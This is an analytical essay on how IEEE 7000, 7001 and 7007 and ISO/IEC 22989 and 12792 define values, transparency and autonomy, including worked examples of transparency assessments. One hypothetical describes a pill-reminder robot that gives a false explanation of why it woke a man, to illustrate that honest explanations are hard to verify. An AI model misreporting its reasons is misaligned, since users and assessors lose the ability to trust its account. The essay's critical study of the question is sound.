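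The example also raises the worry that a company could vote privacy down. In 2021, Spiekermann answered that the team must finally check its ranking against the law and human rights, and that this check ensures privacy ranks above help. A year later, Spiekermann and Winkler wrote only that privacy "might be ranked before helpfulness", or at least high enough for the system to comply. The weaker claim seems safer, because none of the seven ranking criteria mentions the law by name. The group had also debated how a global standard could respect human rights if not every culture shares them, and how it could avoid sliding into relativism.

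The published standard does include a list of typical ethical values in Annex G, though the annex is informative, not binding. Zimmermann and colleagues, who adapted the standard for software teams that work in short cycles, offer the annex as one of three possible starting points. Starting from such a list is very close to the practice Spiekermann warns against.

#### Which ethical theories to use

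The three theories were part of the plan from early on. In *IEEE P7000* (2017), Spiekermann, writing as Spiekermann-Hoff, promised to show in a keynote that June how teams could use them to find relevant values. Philosophers usually treat the three as rivals, so a standard that requires all of them can look inconsistent.

Lee Barford, a member of the working group, defended the combination in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021). He explains that the standard uses the theories as viewpoints from which to look for values, in something like a brainstorming session, and not to decide what is ethical. Utilitarianism, for example, puts happiness above everything else. Barford's article treats this as a mistake, but a team that looks for effects on happiness will still notice things it would otherwise have missed.

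The unifying theory is the "material value ethics" of Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher. Scheler held that values are real qualities that people perceive through feeling, and that things can carry them. In this sense, the shop's green button carries the value of helpfulness. The official definition fits this theory awkwardly because a "conception" exists in someone's mind, while Scheler's values are part of the world. Spiekermann has since written that she departs from the standard where she finds its definitions suboptimal.

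Barford's defence holds for the search for values but less well for the ranking, where the standard does take a side. Spiekermann points out that the second and third ranking criteria come from Kant's duty ethics. The second criterion counts against treating a few people merely as a means, which a committed utilitarian might accept if it helped enough others.

The group also worried that engineers might not understand words such as "virtue" and "personal maxim". The final method still includes both ideas, along with a Value Lead to explain them.

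#### Process or outcome

The question of whether an ethical system may ever fail was about outcomes, since requiring zero faults would have set a standard for the product itself. The published text instead sets out processes that "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical". Using them "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people involved.

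Some conditions for a good process are not binding either. Many members of the group had complained that engineers lack the time and autonomy to work on values. Spiekermann and Winkler list five organisational conditions that they say "must also be met", including enough time and money, openness to a wide group of stakeholders, and commitment from the top. These five appear in the standard's introduction, which is formally not part of the standard and describes them only as policies that make it easier to apply. An auditor could not use that passage to fail a company for ignoring them.

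### IEEE 7007: norms and agents in formal logic

The group that wrote IEEE 7007-2021, the series' ontological standard for robots and automation, had to define its terms even more strictly. An ontology here is a vocabulary whose terms have formal definitions and logical rules, so that a computer can reason with them. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama et al., 2023) describes the standard as a set of ontologies at different levels of abstraction, with concepts, definitions, axioms and use cases.

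An ordinary glossary can leave a word vague, but an ontology makes that difficult. Suppose, as an invented example, that one contains the axiom that every norm applies to at least one agent:

∀n (Norm(n) → ∃a (Agent(a) ∧ AppliesTo(n, a)))

Whether a robot can break a norm depends partly on whether it counts as an agent. Under the British principles of 2010, only humans are responsible agents, while *Ethically Aligned Design* discusses machines as "quasi-autonomous agents" that should follow the norms of their community. Both usages work well enough in prose, but in an ontology the drafters would have to choose one or create separate terms for something that acts and someone who is responsible.

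"Autonomy" is just as ambiguous. Chance and colleagues define autonomous systems as ones that can act with little or no human supervision, but they also cite a set of ethical principles in which autonomy means preserving human decision-making. Giving a system more autonomy in the first sense can leave people with less in the second, so a formal vocabulary cannot use one term for both.

### What became of the series

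At least eight of the 14 original projects became standards. IEEE designations include the year of approval, which makes the order easy to follow:

| Year | Standards approved |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7010 (well-being metrics) |
| 2021 | 7000 (ethical concerns in design), 7001 (transparency), 7005 (employers' data), 7007 (ontologies) |
| 2022 | 7002 (data privacy) |
| 2024 | 7003 (algorithmic bias), 7009 (fail-safe design) |

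The bias project was already on IEEE's list in 2017, so it took about seven years. IEEE added newer projects to the series during that time, including P7014, on machines that imitate empathy. In December 2020, the P7014 group had 28 voting members and a subgroup for "Stakeholders & Definitions", according to *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

IEEE 7000 remains an active standard in IEEE's catalogue (IEEE, 2021). In November 2022, it also became an ISO/IEC standard through a fast-track procedure, which starts from a finished text. ISO and IEC therefore adopted a definition that a few dozen IEEE volunteers had settled, without drafting a new one from scratch.

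### Can a good process certify a bad product?

The standard's developers hoped it would become the leading standard in its field, as ISO 9000 is for quality management (Tagesspiegel, 2021). The comparison also suggests an objection, since quality management standards describe how a company should work, and a company can work in an orderly way and still make something bad.

An online casino could apply IEEE 7000 and still build a more addictive game. It could interview its keenest gamblers, identify excitement as the core value, and complete a Value Register. The first ranking criterion is whether stakeholders, whom the casino would have chosen, agree that the system is good for society.

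Spiekermann replies that honest use of the method can lead a company to decide not to build a system. If the harms outweigh the benefits, she writes, the company should drop it. Spiekermann and Winkler add that EVRs can include measurable thresholds, which certifiers can later test, and that the register shows why a company made each choice. For example, an auditor reading the casino's register could see that nobody had interviewed a gambler's family.

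This helps only if someone outside the company reads the register and has the power to object. The thresholds have a similar weakness, because the team that builds the product also sets them. Spiekermann accepts that ethical success cannot be measured precisely but does not think this makes it less worth pursuing. In the same 2021 article, Barford hopes more modestly that engineers and managers who practise the method will get better at moral judgement.

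The case studies are encouraging but come mostly from Spiekermann's own institute. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told her that the method would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and that he would definitely use it again. The head of the telemedicine start-up was not keen to confront the possible harms of his platform, let alone pay to avoid them. Spiekermann concludes that a company must apply the method before it settles on a business model.

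Nobody has yet shown that products made this way turn out better. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, observes that no one has developed the same software in parallel under different frameworks, which a proper comparison would need. He proposes judging the requirements a method produces, without waiting for a finished product. That test would be easier to run, but it wouldn't show whether the shop's customers actually got their help or their privacy.

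## Transparency: measurable levels at IEEE, appropriate information at SC 42

Under IEEE 7000, the company that builds a product also sets the thresholds the product has to meet. IEEE 7001, the standard on transparency in the same series, describes features an outsider can look for, such as a manual, a data log, or a function that makes a robot explain what it just did. During the same years, SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, defined transparency very differently. It considers a system transparent if "appropriate information" about it is available to "relevant stakeholders".

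Neither committee started with an agreed definition of transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. Its definition varies between guidelines. The European Commission's expert group treats it as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, treats it as a means of understanding and challenging outcomes. Under the British principles of 2010, it meant only that people should know a robot is a machine.

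### How IEEE made transparency testable

IEEE approved the project on 7 December 2016. Its board approved the finished standard on 8 December 2021, and IEEE published it on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Alan Winfield, who had also helped draft BS 8611, chaired the working group. The 2021 paper by Winfield and colleagues is the main account of how the group reached its wording. It describes a draft from June 2020, so the published text may differ in places.

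The group started from a principle in *Ethically Aligned Design* that the basis of a system's decision should always be "discoverable". The general principle of the published standard is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did (IEEE, 2022), which is harder to satisfy. An engineer with full access to a neural network can discover every number that went into a decision and still not understand the decision. The group discussed this problem, and Winfield and colleagues list it among the difficulties of drafting without claiming to have solved it.

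The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder". The information must be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive, and relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. Its level of detail and form must be "meaningful to the stakeholder". The group included the designers because a machine is only part of a larger system of people and technology, and much of the information people need is in design records and manuals. Winfield and colleagues doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, but offer this one as explicit enough to act on.

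The draft defines explainability as one part of transparency, the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". A data log that only a technician can read therefore makes a robot more transparent but not more explainable.

The main difficulty was making transparency measurable, since it is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. The group approached this by asking what a particular person can find out. After an accident, for example, an investigator may discover nothing or may have a detailed timeline, with recognisable steps in between. Early in the project, the group settled on a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). At each level, the assessor checks whether the required feature is demonstrably present. The group chose five levels as a compromise between making fine distinctions and keeping the levels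 easy to tell apart.

### Five groups of people, five scales

The draft has a separate scale for each of five groups:

- Users need to know what the system is doing and why. A person with a care robot might want to ask what it would do if she fell.
- The general public and bystanders share streets and hospitals with these machines, which may be recording them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system.
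- Accident investigators need a record of what happened and, ideally, of the machine's internal decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings and may ask how well the company is run.

The scales are independent, so a robot can score 4 for investigators and 1 for users. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of them, as they apply to robots:

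| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
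| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything in levels 1 to 3. A maker may offer users the simulation without the manual, because the users' levels are not cumulative.

Level 1 for the public comes from the proposed Turing Red Flag law, under which people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. This makes the British principle about a robot's machine nature something an assessor can check.

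The working group also had to decide whether to describe good existing practice, in which case most well-designed systems would score highly, or go beyond it. It chose to go further, as other groups in the 7000 series had, so only level 1 reflects what a well-designed system could be expected to have already. Some higher levels depended on techniques that were still research topics in 2021, including the "why" and "what if" functions. The paper does not record whether anyone in the group opposed the decision to go further.

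A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual would be enough for most robots. Winfield and colleagues accept that saying only "system x is compliant with P7001" would be misleading, and want makers to report the score for each group.

### A toy and a vacuum cleaner

Under the draft, an assessor can score an existing system in a System Transparency Assessment, or a designer can set target levels for a new one in a System Transparency Specification. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, the imaginary teddy bear from the earlier work on BS 8611. They illustrate the specification with nextVac, an imaginary company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals and care homes.

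| Group | RoboTED: level found | nextVac: level required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

RoboTED gets its user scores from an interactive online guide and a manual that warns parents about addiction, deception and trusting the toy too much. It reaches level 1 for the public by announcing that it is a robot when it is switched on or wakes from sleep, though a strict assessor might object that a child who joins the game later hears no announcement. RoboTED has a safety certificate for electric toys, with documents on how the maker tested it, and its data log reaches level 2 for investigators. The log exists only because an earlier risk assessment recommended one, and the maker can produce that assessment for lawyers.

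nextVac starts by visiting hospitals and talking to staff and cleaning contractors. It then writes down a target for each group with a reason. Lights and sounds will show bystanders what the cleaner is doing, and public information will explain what data it stores. Certifiers will get a simulation of the robot as well as documents. For lawyers, the company will keep complete audit trails of its quality management, its ethical risk assessment and its ethical governance.

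nextVac also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides against a "why did you do that?" function because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and does not need a complex interface. RoboTED's assessment gives no such reasons. It simply records that the toy reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, although the toy talks with children, recognises faces and might well have to explain itself. As a result, the vacuum cleaner has higher targets than the talking bear has scores. The draft has no rule against this. It leaves the choice of level to an ethical risk assessment, for which Winfield and colleagues suggest BS 8611, and that guide leaves the hardest judgements to the assessors.

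### What divided the working group, and what it left out

The members discussed whether a plain record is enough or people need an explanation. A log of sensor readings is hard to misrepresent but means little to most people. An explanation is easier to understand, but it is the system's own interpretation of what happened and could add errors or bias. The draft includes both, mostly giving logs to investigators and explanations to users at the higher levels. Winfield and colleagues do not say who held which view.

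They also worried that explanations could make people trust a system too much, and cited an experiment in which tools for interpreting a model made people over-confident in it. They worried about privacy too, because RoboTED could reveal personal information about the child who owned it while explaining itself. The members found it hard to foresee what some groups would want the information for, and so hard to decide what to require for them.

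The published standard covers what a pedestrian, for example, can learn about a delivery robot. It also covers how the parts of a single system interact, the engineering process, and the data used to train a system. It does not cover transparency between systems, such as what two delivery robots can learn about each other, or advise designers on how to achieve any level. IEEE calls it an "umbrella" from which standards for particular fields, such as vehicles or medicine, might develop.

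In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) at the European Commission reviewed a later draft, from October 2021, for its usefulness to the EU's planned AI Act. They found the levels well defined but words such as "detailed", "accessible" and "appropriate" too loose. They also thought it unclear how to assess the highest levels systematically, such as those that require explanations in natural language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored the draft's coverage of the proposed Act at 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency. The transparency score is low because the proposed Act required particular items in a product's instructions, whereas the IEEE draft mostly concerns how a system explains its behaviour.

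### SC 42's two definitions

The evidence for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the published wording. The subcommittee's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a page made for collaboration in one of its working groups, reproduces the definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 and several related documents.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency twice. An organisation is transparent if "appropriate activities and decisions are communicated to relevant stakeholders" in a way that is "comprehensive, accessible and understandable". A system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders".

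The definition for systems is weaker because it only requires information to be available, not communicated, and does not require anyone to understand it. A company that put a 900-page technical file on its website could argue that its product was transparent. A critic could reply that the file is not appropriate information for a patient or pensioner who cannot understand it, and the definition would not settle who was right.

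Both definitions depend mostly on the words "appropriate" and "relevant". If a contract requires the supplier of a loan-scoring system to ensure the system's transparency, the supplier must make appropriate information available to relevant stakeholders. Someone must still decide whether a rejected applicant is a relevant stakeholder, and whether the source of the training data is appropriate information to give them. The definition does not specify who decides, so unless the contract or a law does, the supplier will usually make the first decision.

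A note to the definition says appropriate information "can include" features, performance, limitations, components, design choices, data sources and other items. The list is useful, but "can" makes every item optional. According to a second note, inappropriate disclosure can violate "security, privacy or confidentiality requirements", and the definition for organisations has a similar note. "Appropriate" therefore limits disclosure as well as calling for it. There are good reasons for the limits, since publishing how a fraud detector works helps fraudsters. But a confidentiality requirement can also come from a contract the company itself signed.

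The phrase "appropriate information" is easy to agree on because a delegation that wants makers to open their source code and one that wants to protect trade secrets can both vote for it. This may be why the committee chose it, but the published text is not enough to confirm that.

### Access to algorithm and data

Another subcommittee, SC 7, which covers software and systems engineering, had already adopted a simpler definition. According to the matrix, its *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020) defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used by the AI-based system". This suits software testers, who can do more with a system if they can see inside it. The definition treats transparency as a matter of degree and does not mention stakeholders, appropriateness or confidentiality.

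Under this definition, a program with public code and data is highly transparent even if it has no manual and none of its users understand it, while a well-documented product with secret code has little transparency. The same report defines "algorithm", in machine learning, as the algorithm that creates a model from training data, and treats the model as separate. Read literally, the definition of transparency therefore covers the training method and the data but not the trained model, which makes the decisions. The drafters may not have intended this. As a technical report, the document also cannot impose requirements.

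ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's matrix appears to mark the testing report's definition as an early one, now deprecated. However, the matrix is a working aid, not a committee decision.

The two ISO/IEC documents also define explainability differently. In ISO/IEC 22989 it is the property of expressing the "important factors" behind a system's results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that an explanation is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system did the best thing. In the testing report, explainability is the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". (The report also defines interpretability, as the level of understanding how the underlying technology works.)

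A loan system might tell a woman that her short employment history counted against her. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the system is explainable to some extent because it has expressed an important factor, even if she doesn't follow the reasoning. In the testing report, explainability is how much anyone understands about how the system reached its result. For the IEEE group, explainability depends on what non-experts can access, so an explanation that only a bank's own analysts could use would not count.

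### ISO/IEC 12792: a list of things to disclose

SC 42 could have made "appropriate information" more precise in its next document on the subject. ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology* (2025), is a taxonomy that classifies the information people might need about an AI system. When the project began, ISO/IEC said it aimed to make terminology consistent and provide a basis for later standards for particular technologies, industries or regions. The project description also suggested optional forms for different readers, comparable to Google's "Model Cards", IBM's "FactSheets" and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes", which are those companies' own formats for documenting AI. SC 42 wrote the standard with JTC 21, the European committee on AI.

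The taxonomy has four parts:

| Part | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, uses to avoid, logging, test results |
| Model | Type of technology, how the developer built it, computing costs |
| Dataset | Where the data came from, biases, how people prepared it |

The parts are modular because one company's system often contains another company's model. A developer that releases a general-purpose model as open source can document both the model and its recommended uses. A company that builds the model into a product can refer to the model documentation and document the product itself. It may also omit the developer's advice on uses if it considers that advice irrelevant. This avoids a lot of duplicate paperwork, but it also lets the second company decide which of the developer's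 warnings its customers will see.

The list is far more specific than the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, but it does not set out which items a company must disclose. Under clause 5.3, the elements are useful to consider "in at least some cases". Some will not apply. For example, the language of a dataset may not matter to a system that analyses images. Disclosing others may not be appropriate. The clause's examples are source code with proprietary parts, the funder of a dataset where a contract prevents disclosure, and the pay of the people who labelled the data, where disclosure could conflict with privacy. An organisation can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each item to define "the appropriate level of transparency" for its own use.

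Clause 5.3 seems to be a late addition. The contents list of the enquiry draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote in April 2024 has no separate clause on constraints, but the final draft of May 2025 does. National bodies commented between the two drafts, so the clause could be a response to companies worried about trade secrets. But several of its examples refer to later clauses, so the editors may have just collected caveats already scattered through the document. The final draft also gained a clause on transparency goals and more detailed headings on environmental disclosure, so not all the changes favoured secrecy.

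The published text also describes transparency in two slightly different ways, though both descriptions cite the same clause of ISO/IEC 22989. In the introduction, transparency means that stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system", while in clause 5.4 it means that appropriate information is available to relevant stakeholders. The introduction's version would give people more, because information can be available without anyone receiving it.

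### One robot under both approaches

A hypothetical robot reminds people who live alone to take their pills, and it comes with a printed manual. It records its surroundings and keeps a time-stamped log of its sensor readings, commands and movements in the company's own format. Users can't ask it why it did something. The company trained it on recordings of older people's voices and, because of a contract, will not say who supplied them.

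The company claims level 1 for users and level 3 for accident investigators. An assessor working from the IEEE draft would accept the first claim but reduce the second to level 2, because level 3 requires a log in a standard format that includes the robot's high-level decisions. If the company also claimed a high level for certifiers, saying nothing about the recordings could count against it, since the higher levels for learning systems can require details of where the training data came from.

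But the assessor can't fail the robot for having no "why" function, because the company never claimed level 3 for users. The assessor also can't say that level 1 is too low for a frail person who depends on the robot for her medicine. Under the standard, the assessor tests only what the company claims, and the company decides what to claim unless a regulator or a buyer sets a minimum, which a hospital could do in one line of a contract.

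Now suppose the hospital's contract says only that the robot shall be transparent as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it. The assessor could fail a company that told nobody anything, or one that informed its investors but not its customers. In most other cases, the company would have a defence. The manual and a page on the robot's intended purposes are available information. The missing "why" function is irrelevant, because explainability is a separate property. If the assessor asks about the voice recordings, the company can point to the note on confidentiality and to clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 12792, which allows a contract as a reason not to disclose who funded a dataset.

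The hospital could do better by choosing items from the taxonomy. If its contract required the company to disclose the robot's functional limitations, uses to avoid and data provenance, an assessor could fail the company for omitting any of them. ISO/IEC 12792 can therefore support a strict test once someone outside the company has chosen the items.

| Feature of the robot | IEEE 7001 (2020 draft) | ISO/IEC 22989 and 12792 |
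|---|---|---|
| Printed manual | Meets level 1 for users | Counts as available information |
| Log in the company's own format | Fails a claim to level 3 for investigators | An item the company can describe or leave out |
| No "why" function | Fails a claim to level 3 for users, if the company makes one | No grounds to fail it |
| Secret supplier of recordings | Could fail a claim to a high level for certifiers | Confidentiality is a possible defence |

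Honesty is harder to test. Suppose the company adds a "why" function, and the robot wakes a man at night. When he asks why, it answers that his pill was due, but the log shows that it had mistaken his cough for a command. On a quick check, the robot reaches level 3 because the function is present. An assessor who compared the answer with the log could still fail it, because the IEEE definition requires honest information. The ISO/IEC definitions of transparency don't mention honesty, so an assessor using them would have to argue that false information is not appropriate. Most people would accept that argument, but a company's lawyer might dispute it.

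This problem extends beyond the imaginary robot. Soler Garrido and colleagues quote a draft of another SC 42 document, ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability, which acknowledges that for a number of methods it is "still an open research question" whether the explanations reflect how the system reached its decision. Chatbots now answer "why did you do that?" fluently, so a maker can supply the function far more easily than in 2021, but it has not become similarly easy to check that the answer is true.

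### Which approach is better?

The IEEE scale is strong because a claim made on it can be shown to be wrong. Buyers can use it to compare two robots, and makers can see from a low score what to add. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessment is worthwhile even for machine learning systems that cannot reach the higher levels, because it exposes the gaps.

However, an assessor who confirms that a robot has a manual still doesn't know whether anyone understands the robot. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports that researchers haven't agreed on how to define or measure a robot's transparency, and that laypeople may understand the word differently from specialists. It proposes a questionnaire on how transparent a robot's behaviour seems to people, which it presents as probably the first of its kind. A robot could score well on the IEEE scale but badly on the questionnaire,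 or the reverse if it gave pleasant but false explanations.

An advantage of SC 42's approach is that it fits almost any system. A music recommender and a surgical robot need different disclosures, and a fixed list would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other. The risks its notes mention are real, and the IEEE group faced the same conflicts with privacy and security. The word "appropriate" also lets a law, a regulator or a later standard specify what information is appropriate in a particular field. Until one of them does, a company can withhold a lot and still call its product transparent. For a buyer who wants to know what a claim of transparency means, the IEEE scale is more useful today, if the maker publishes the score for every stakeholder group.

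There is little public evidence that makers use either document. Both worked examples from the IEEE group are fictional. Chance and colleagues discuss IEEE 7001 as a tool for assessing autonomous systems, which shows academic interest but not commercial use. Winfield and colleagues hoped for follow-up standards (7001.1, 7001.2 and so on), which they said would be one sign of success, but IEEE lists no active projects for the working group. The IEEE Standards Association article *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* links the standard to CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency among other things. But the transparency criteria that Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed for that programme date from December 2019, two years before IEEE approved the standard, so a certificate does not prove that a company used IEEE 7001.

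ISO/IEC 12792 has been out for only a year. The European standards bodies adopted it without changes, and their national members had to make it a national standard by May 2026. That makes it official in more than thirty countries, but its use remains voluntary. JTC 21 is writing a separate text on transparency for the AI Act, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as still under development in 2026. IEEE 7001 is free to read, while ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for its 45-page transparency taxonomy, which may also affect who uses the two standards.

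*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy, and found that current practice served the users worst. This suggests that ordinary users have the most to gain from better standards. However, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the sample may not be typical, and the survey did not test either standard. The published tables in the 2020 IEEE draft cover two groups, and the top level is blank only for users.

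## Autonomy: a definition that few existing systems meet

IEEE 7001 covers the transparency of "autonomous systems", which for IEEE include care robots, delivery robots and driverless cars. Under ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its goal, or the domain people intended it for, without outside control. Almost no machine on sale can do that. Suppose a hospital's contract required a robot that reminds people to take their pills to conform to IEEE 7001, but took its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989. The supplier could then argue that the transparency standard did not apply to the robot.

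Older ISO and IEC definitions of autonomy are far easier to meet, and much of the robotics industry still uses the word in the older sense.

### Four definitions

The oldest of these definitions is in ISO 8373, the international vocabulary for robots, which had a 2012 edition. A later draft defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks based on current state and sensing" without human intervention. People choose the task, and the robot works out how to do it from what its sensors detect. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, which a note suggests judging by the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence from people. ISO 8373 defines a robot as a mechanism with some degree of autonomy, so a machine with none is not a robot.

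Two technical reports from 2020 defined autonomy differently, and both definitions appear in the matrix of terms from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The testing report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, defines autonomy as the "ability of a system to work for sustained periods without human intervention". This definition does not mention sensing or specify how long a sustained period is, so some very simple devices meet it. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute, points out that fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control. A fire alarm can work for years on one battery, so it would count as autonomous under the testing report's definition.

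SC 42's own report on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TR 24028, describes an autonomous system as "governed by its own rules as the result of self-learning". A note adds that such systems have no external control or oversight. This definition depends mainly on where the rules came from. An underwater survey vehicle that spends weeks alone at sea would not meet it if engineers had written all its rules, while a spam filter that retrains itself every night might meet it if nobody supervised the filter.

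*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) dropped the reference to learning. It defines an autonomous system as one that can change its goal, or the domain people intended it for, without "external intervention, control or oversight". A robot lawnmower meets the ISO 8373 definition when it mows the lawn without help. To meet the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, it would have to be able to switch by itself to mowing the neighbour's lawn or guarding the house. SC 42's matrix appears to mark both 2020 definitions as early and now deprecated.

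Under ISO/IEC 22989, the lawnmower is "automated", because under specified conditions it "functions without human intervention". ISO/IEC 22989 adapts this definition from a general computing vocabulary of 2015, and it is close to the meaning of autonomy in both ISO 8373 and the testing report. ISO/IEC 22989 also changes the definition of a robot to match, calling it an "automation system" and not mentioning a degree of autonomy. Its notes on a robot's control system and on types of robot still closely resemble those in ISO 8373.

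### Heteronomy and the levels of automation

The drafters also needed a word for systems that are not autonomous, and chose "heteronomous", a term best known from Kant's moral philosophy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) explains that autonomy comes from the Greek for giving oneself the law. Heteronomy means taking the law from someone else. The standard uses "heteronomous" to describe a system "operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight".

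Clause 5.13 of ISO/IEC 22989 arranges systems on a scale:

| Level | What it means | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator controls everything | Heteronomous |
| Assistance | The system helps an operator | Heteronomous |
| Partial automation | Some functions run by themselves, but someone outside controls the system | Heteronomous |
| Conditional automation | The system does a specific job for a sustained time, with someone ready to take over | Heteronomous |
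| High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention | Heteronomous |
| Full automation | The system does its whole mission without outside intervention | Heteronomous |
| Autonomy | The system can change its goals or domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight | Autonomous |

The names of the six lower levels match the levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineers' association, developed for cars. ISO (2021) published those levels jointly with SAE eleven months before ISO/IEC 22989 appeared. SC 42 added autonomy above them as a seventh level. But some of the names have different meanings in the two standards. High automation in a car means the system does all the driving within certain limits, such as one city or good weather, while in ISO/IEC 22989 it means the system does only part of its mission without outside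 intervention.

The boundary between heteronomous and autonomous systems is also less clear than it looks in the table. If a bankrupt company leaves a weather station running on a mountain, the station cannot change its goal, so it isn't autonomous. But nobody controls or oversees it, so it doesn't fit the definition of heteronomous either. In the table, it would presumably still fall under full automation, which is classed as heteronomous. SC 42's statement of purpose for a later document on controllability, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), has the same problem, because it describes heteronomous systems as ranging "from no external control to direct control".

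### Why the drafters made it so strict

ISO/IEC 22989 avoids the popular use of "autonomous" for automation and explains why in a note to clause 5.13. According to the note, autonomy in law means the capacity to govern oneself, and even the most advanced AI systems lack this capacity because they run on algorithms and obey their operators' commands.

SAE International had already made almost the same argument about cars. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that "autonomous" once referred to systems that could make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but came to mean the same as "automated". SAE objects that this broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help. If a car needs data from other vehicles to do something important, SAE would call it cooperative, not autonomous. SAE revised this taxonomy with an ISO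 committee on transport, so part of ISO knew the argument before SC 42 finished its own standard.

This helps explain the strict wording. The drafters seem to have defined autonomy much more to keep people from applying the word to existing products than to describe any product.

Three participants, Paul Cotton, Milan Patel and Wei Wei, presented the standard at a workshop in May 2022, two months before publication. Their slides in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO/IEC AI Workshop Series* (2022) call defining "AI system" the most challenging task and the one on which the experts spent the most time. Consensus was hard to reach because people with different backgrounds had different views. One slide compares the result with the OECD's definition, which ends with a sentence about AI systems operating with "varying levels of autonomy". SC 42's version has nearly the same sentence but replaces "autonomy"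 with "automation". The change fits the note in clause 5.13, but the slides don't explain it or mention any argument about it.

Other talks in the same session used the word differently. Charalambos Freed of Nilfisk, which makes cleaning machines, said a floor cleaner goes "from manual to autonomous mode", meaning it works unattended. He also chairs the group behind an IEC safety standard for "autonomous" floor machines. Kenzo Nonami showed five levels of autonomy for drones. Hajime Yamada, who spoke about technology for older people, meant the autonomy of the person. If someone whose judgement is failing asks for help to go for a walk on a cold day, an AI system may have to weigh her safety against her autonomy. Under the standard that Cotton, Patel and Wei presented later in the session, the floor cleaner and the drones would count as automated rather than autonomous.

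Wael Diab, the chair of SC 42, later stressed how varied the participants were. He said in ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022) that 35 countries voted on the enquiry draft and that the experts included ethicists, lawyers and regulators. He added that one reason for having a common language was that even technologists from different areas often misunderstand each other.

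### Is the narrow definition a good one?

One argument for this definition is that, like the British principles of 2010, it keeps responsibility with people. If a system is heteronomous, whoever set its goals can't easily blame the machine. But a definition alone does little to ensure this. As bidt notes, liability generally depends on whether someone acted wilfully or negligently. With machine learning, it may be negligent to launch a system without being able to justify why it is dependable enough. A court could consider that regardless of whether the company had called the system autonomous.

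The argument about hype is stronger, because "autonomous" sounds impressive in an advertisement and can also make people imagine a machine that nobody can control. The drafters were wary of such words in general, and they write in the introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 that terms such as "understanding" and "decisions" are not intended to anthropomorphise AI systems. A narrow definition also excludes the fire alarm. It is close to the philosophical sense in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, where autonomy is the ability to decide the goal of one's actions. Engineers would therefore have a word ready if machines acquired that ability.

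On the other side, bidt objects that the ISO/IEC 22989 definition contradicts several others in which people set the goal in advance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the autonomy of an unmanned vehicle as its ability to achieve goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)". A German expert forum described a system as autonomous only if it could achieve a predetermined goal independently. Both definitions treat pursuing an assigned goal as part of autonomy, whereas under ISO/IEC 22989 a system that can do only that has no autonomy. According to bidt, it is also unclear how far a machine could choose a goal of its "own", or how that goal would relate to people's reasons for building the machine.

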